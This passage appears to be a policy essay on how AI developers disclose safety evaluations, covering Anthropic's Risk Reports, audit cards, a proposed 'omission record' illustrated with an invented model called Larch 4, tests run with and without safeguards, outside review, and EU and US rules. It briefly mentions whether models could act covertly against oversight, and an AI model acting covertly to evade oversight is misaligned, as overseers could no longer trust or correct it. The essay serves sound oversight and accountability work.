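The 2026 reports address part of the complaint. Anthropic's August Risk Report sets out its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the others depend on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Mowshowitz finds several of the claims weak, but he can say which ones and why, which nobody can do with a bare score. The report's sections on biology and automated research are less formal. OpenAI has also published numerical thresholds for its new tests of advanced biology.

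Companies still seldom say what results would change their minds. Anthropic declines in its policy to name the deciding tests in advance, and OpenAI has not set a level of concern for its simulated-laboratory test. Elicitation is also hard to judge. In the RNA design challenge for Mythos 5.1, the human participants had two to three hours, and the model had one million tokens, which cost about $50 at most, several times less than an expert's time would have cost. Anthropic disclosed the budget, but a reader also needs to know whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. GovAI adds that Anthropic's Risk Reports still largely rely on the company's own account.

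### What to publish when a test is missing

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report the context of an evaluation. An audit card covers who did the evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also includes the reasons for the main choices, the assumptions and limitations, whether the evaluators will repeat the test, and what would make the result obsolete, such as substantial further training. A developer can put all this in its system card.

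Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid them. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that says nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets full marks for that item.

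The developer should be just as open about a dropped test and publish a short omission record that gives the reason, the evidence for that reason, the substitute, the result that would have changed the developer's mind, and the date of the next test. The table shows an example for Larch 4, an invented model available only through its developer's interface.

| Entry | Larch 4, released March 10, 2027 |
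|---|---|
| Missing test | Eight-week laboratory trial with novices, postponed until after release |
| Reason | Time; the company has no objection to the trial's validity |
| Evidence | Without safeguards, Larch 4 got 116 of 200 unpublished troubleshooting questions right and Larch 3 got 110. Neither score rose between 5 million and 50 million tokens |
| Substitute | These questions, plus the autumn 2026 trial of Larch 3, in which 24 of 120 novices succeeded with the model and 20 of 120 without it |
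| What would have changed the decision | 130 or more right answers, ten percentage points above Larch 3 |
| Resulting claim | Larch 4 probably does not much more than double a novice's chance of success. No claim about specialists |
| Next test | Trial starts April 5, with results by July 30. If they are late, only vetted users keep access to advanced biology functions |

The record is specific enough for an auditor to check. Larch 4 scored three percentage points higher than Larch 3. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −7 to +13 points, so Larch 4 could be more than ten points better, enough to have changed the decision. With 800 questions and the same percentages, the interval would be about −2 to +8, which excludes a ten-point gain. The auditor could ask for those extra questions before the release, and running them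 would take little extra work. If the company had written only that Larch 4 was "similar to its predecessor," nobody outside could have seen that the test was too small to rule out a ten-point gain.

An open-weight developer could not use this record, because by July 30 anyone who wanted a copy of the model would have one.

A developer can list "none" as the substitute if that is true. If it lists its safeguards, it should show that they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August Risk Report, which counts in the report's favor.

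### Results with and without safeguards

The Larch 4 record gives the model's scores without safeguards. A full report should also describe how the model behaves with them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* explains what a developer can do in each of four cases.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Reliably refuses | Release, probably even for download |
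| No dangerous ability found | Often helps | Release, but fix the refusals before building a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability | Reliably refuses | Offer it through a restricted interface and protect the weights from theft |
| Dangerous ability | Often helps | Hold it back until the safeguards are stronger |

If a developer drops the test without safeguards, it can't tell the first case from the third, and publishing the weights might be safe only in the first. If it drops the test with safeguards, it can't tell the third case from the fourth. The developer should note either gap in the omission record.

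The paper found that in early 2025 companies rarely reported results for models both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could remove them by training the model further. Anthropic reported results only for a "low-refusal" version of its models, without defining the term. OpenAI reported both for o1. SecureBio recently tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards, which shows that outside testers can now do both if the developer gives them access.

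### Who checks the developer's account

Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Dropping a biology test would not trigger a review by itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

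Anthropic has invited more review than its policy requires. METR's criticism of the staff survey came from one such review, which Anthropic sought even though it had not concluded that any model had crossed the research threshold. For Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic gave outside testers a nearly final version to check for risks such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities.

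When the policy does require a review, the reviewer sees the whole report except what Anthropic must legally withhold. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days and expects to answer follow-up questions, but it doesn't promise access to the model or the raw results. In a 2025 pilot, METR received more, including a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and the internal evidence for an earlier conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not passed an autonomy threshold. Such access would let a reviewer check whether the reason in an omission record matches what staff wrote at the time.

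A review can also come too late to affect a release. On May 8, METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic says it will work toward having reviews finished before its board considers a report, but it does not yet require this.

Under the policy's independence rules, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that questions remain about the field's independence.

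### What the law requires

The European Union's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Developers who sign the code must run light tests, such as automated ones, at set points in a model's development, and a full assessment before release. For their most capable models, they must also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. This is close to Righetti's schedule, except that the code mentions uplift studies only as one possible method.

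The code also requires two of the entries in an omission record. Developers must explain in detail why they consider the risk acceptable and state what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If new findings seriously undermine an evaluation's validity, and with it the case that the risk is acceptable, the developer must repeat the full assessment and update its report.

Outside evaluators get better access under the code than under Anthropic's policy. After release, developers must give some of them free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could use the version with the fewest safeguards to run a test the developer did not run. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings or, in most cases, delay publication by more than 30 business days.

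The Code of Practice exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed from the six-monthly updates and from the requirement to give outside evaluators access. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, says the exemption also covers the duty to have outsiders evaluate the model and depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. A developer therefore still has to run benchmarks to qualify. The public may never see the developer's argument that a model qualifies, since the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers need not publish even a summary of the report for such a model.

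California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires disclosure but doesn't name any test. Its fullest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can meet the last requirement by reporting that none were.

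The law has no exemption for similar models, but the developer's own framework determines when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Dropping a test that the developer specifically promised in its framework probably counts as a material change. But a developer that promised only "appropriate evaluations" can drop the test without explaining why, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

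New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The amendments may have changed either duty, so an auditor would need to check the amended text before relying on them.

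Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, and continually disclose results and incidents. A general duty to test would still let a company choose a weak test or quietly drop a good one. Legislators could reduce that problem by also requiring an omission record.
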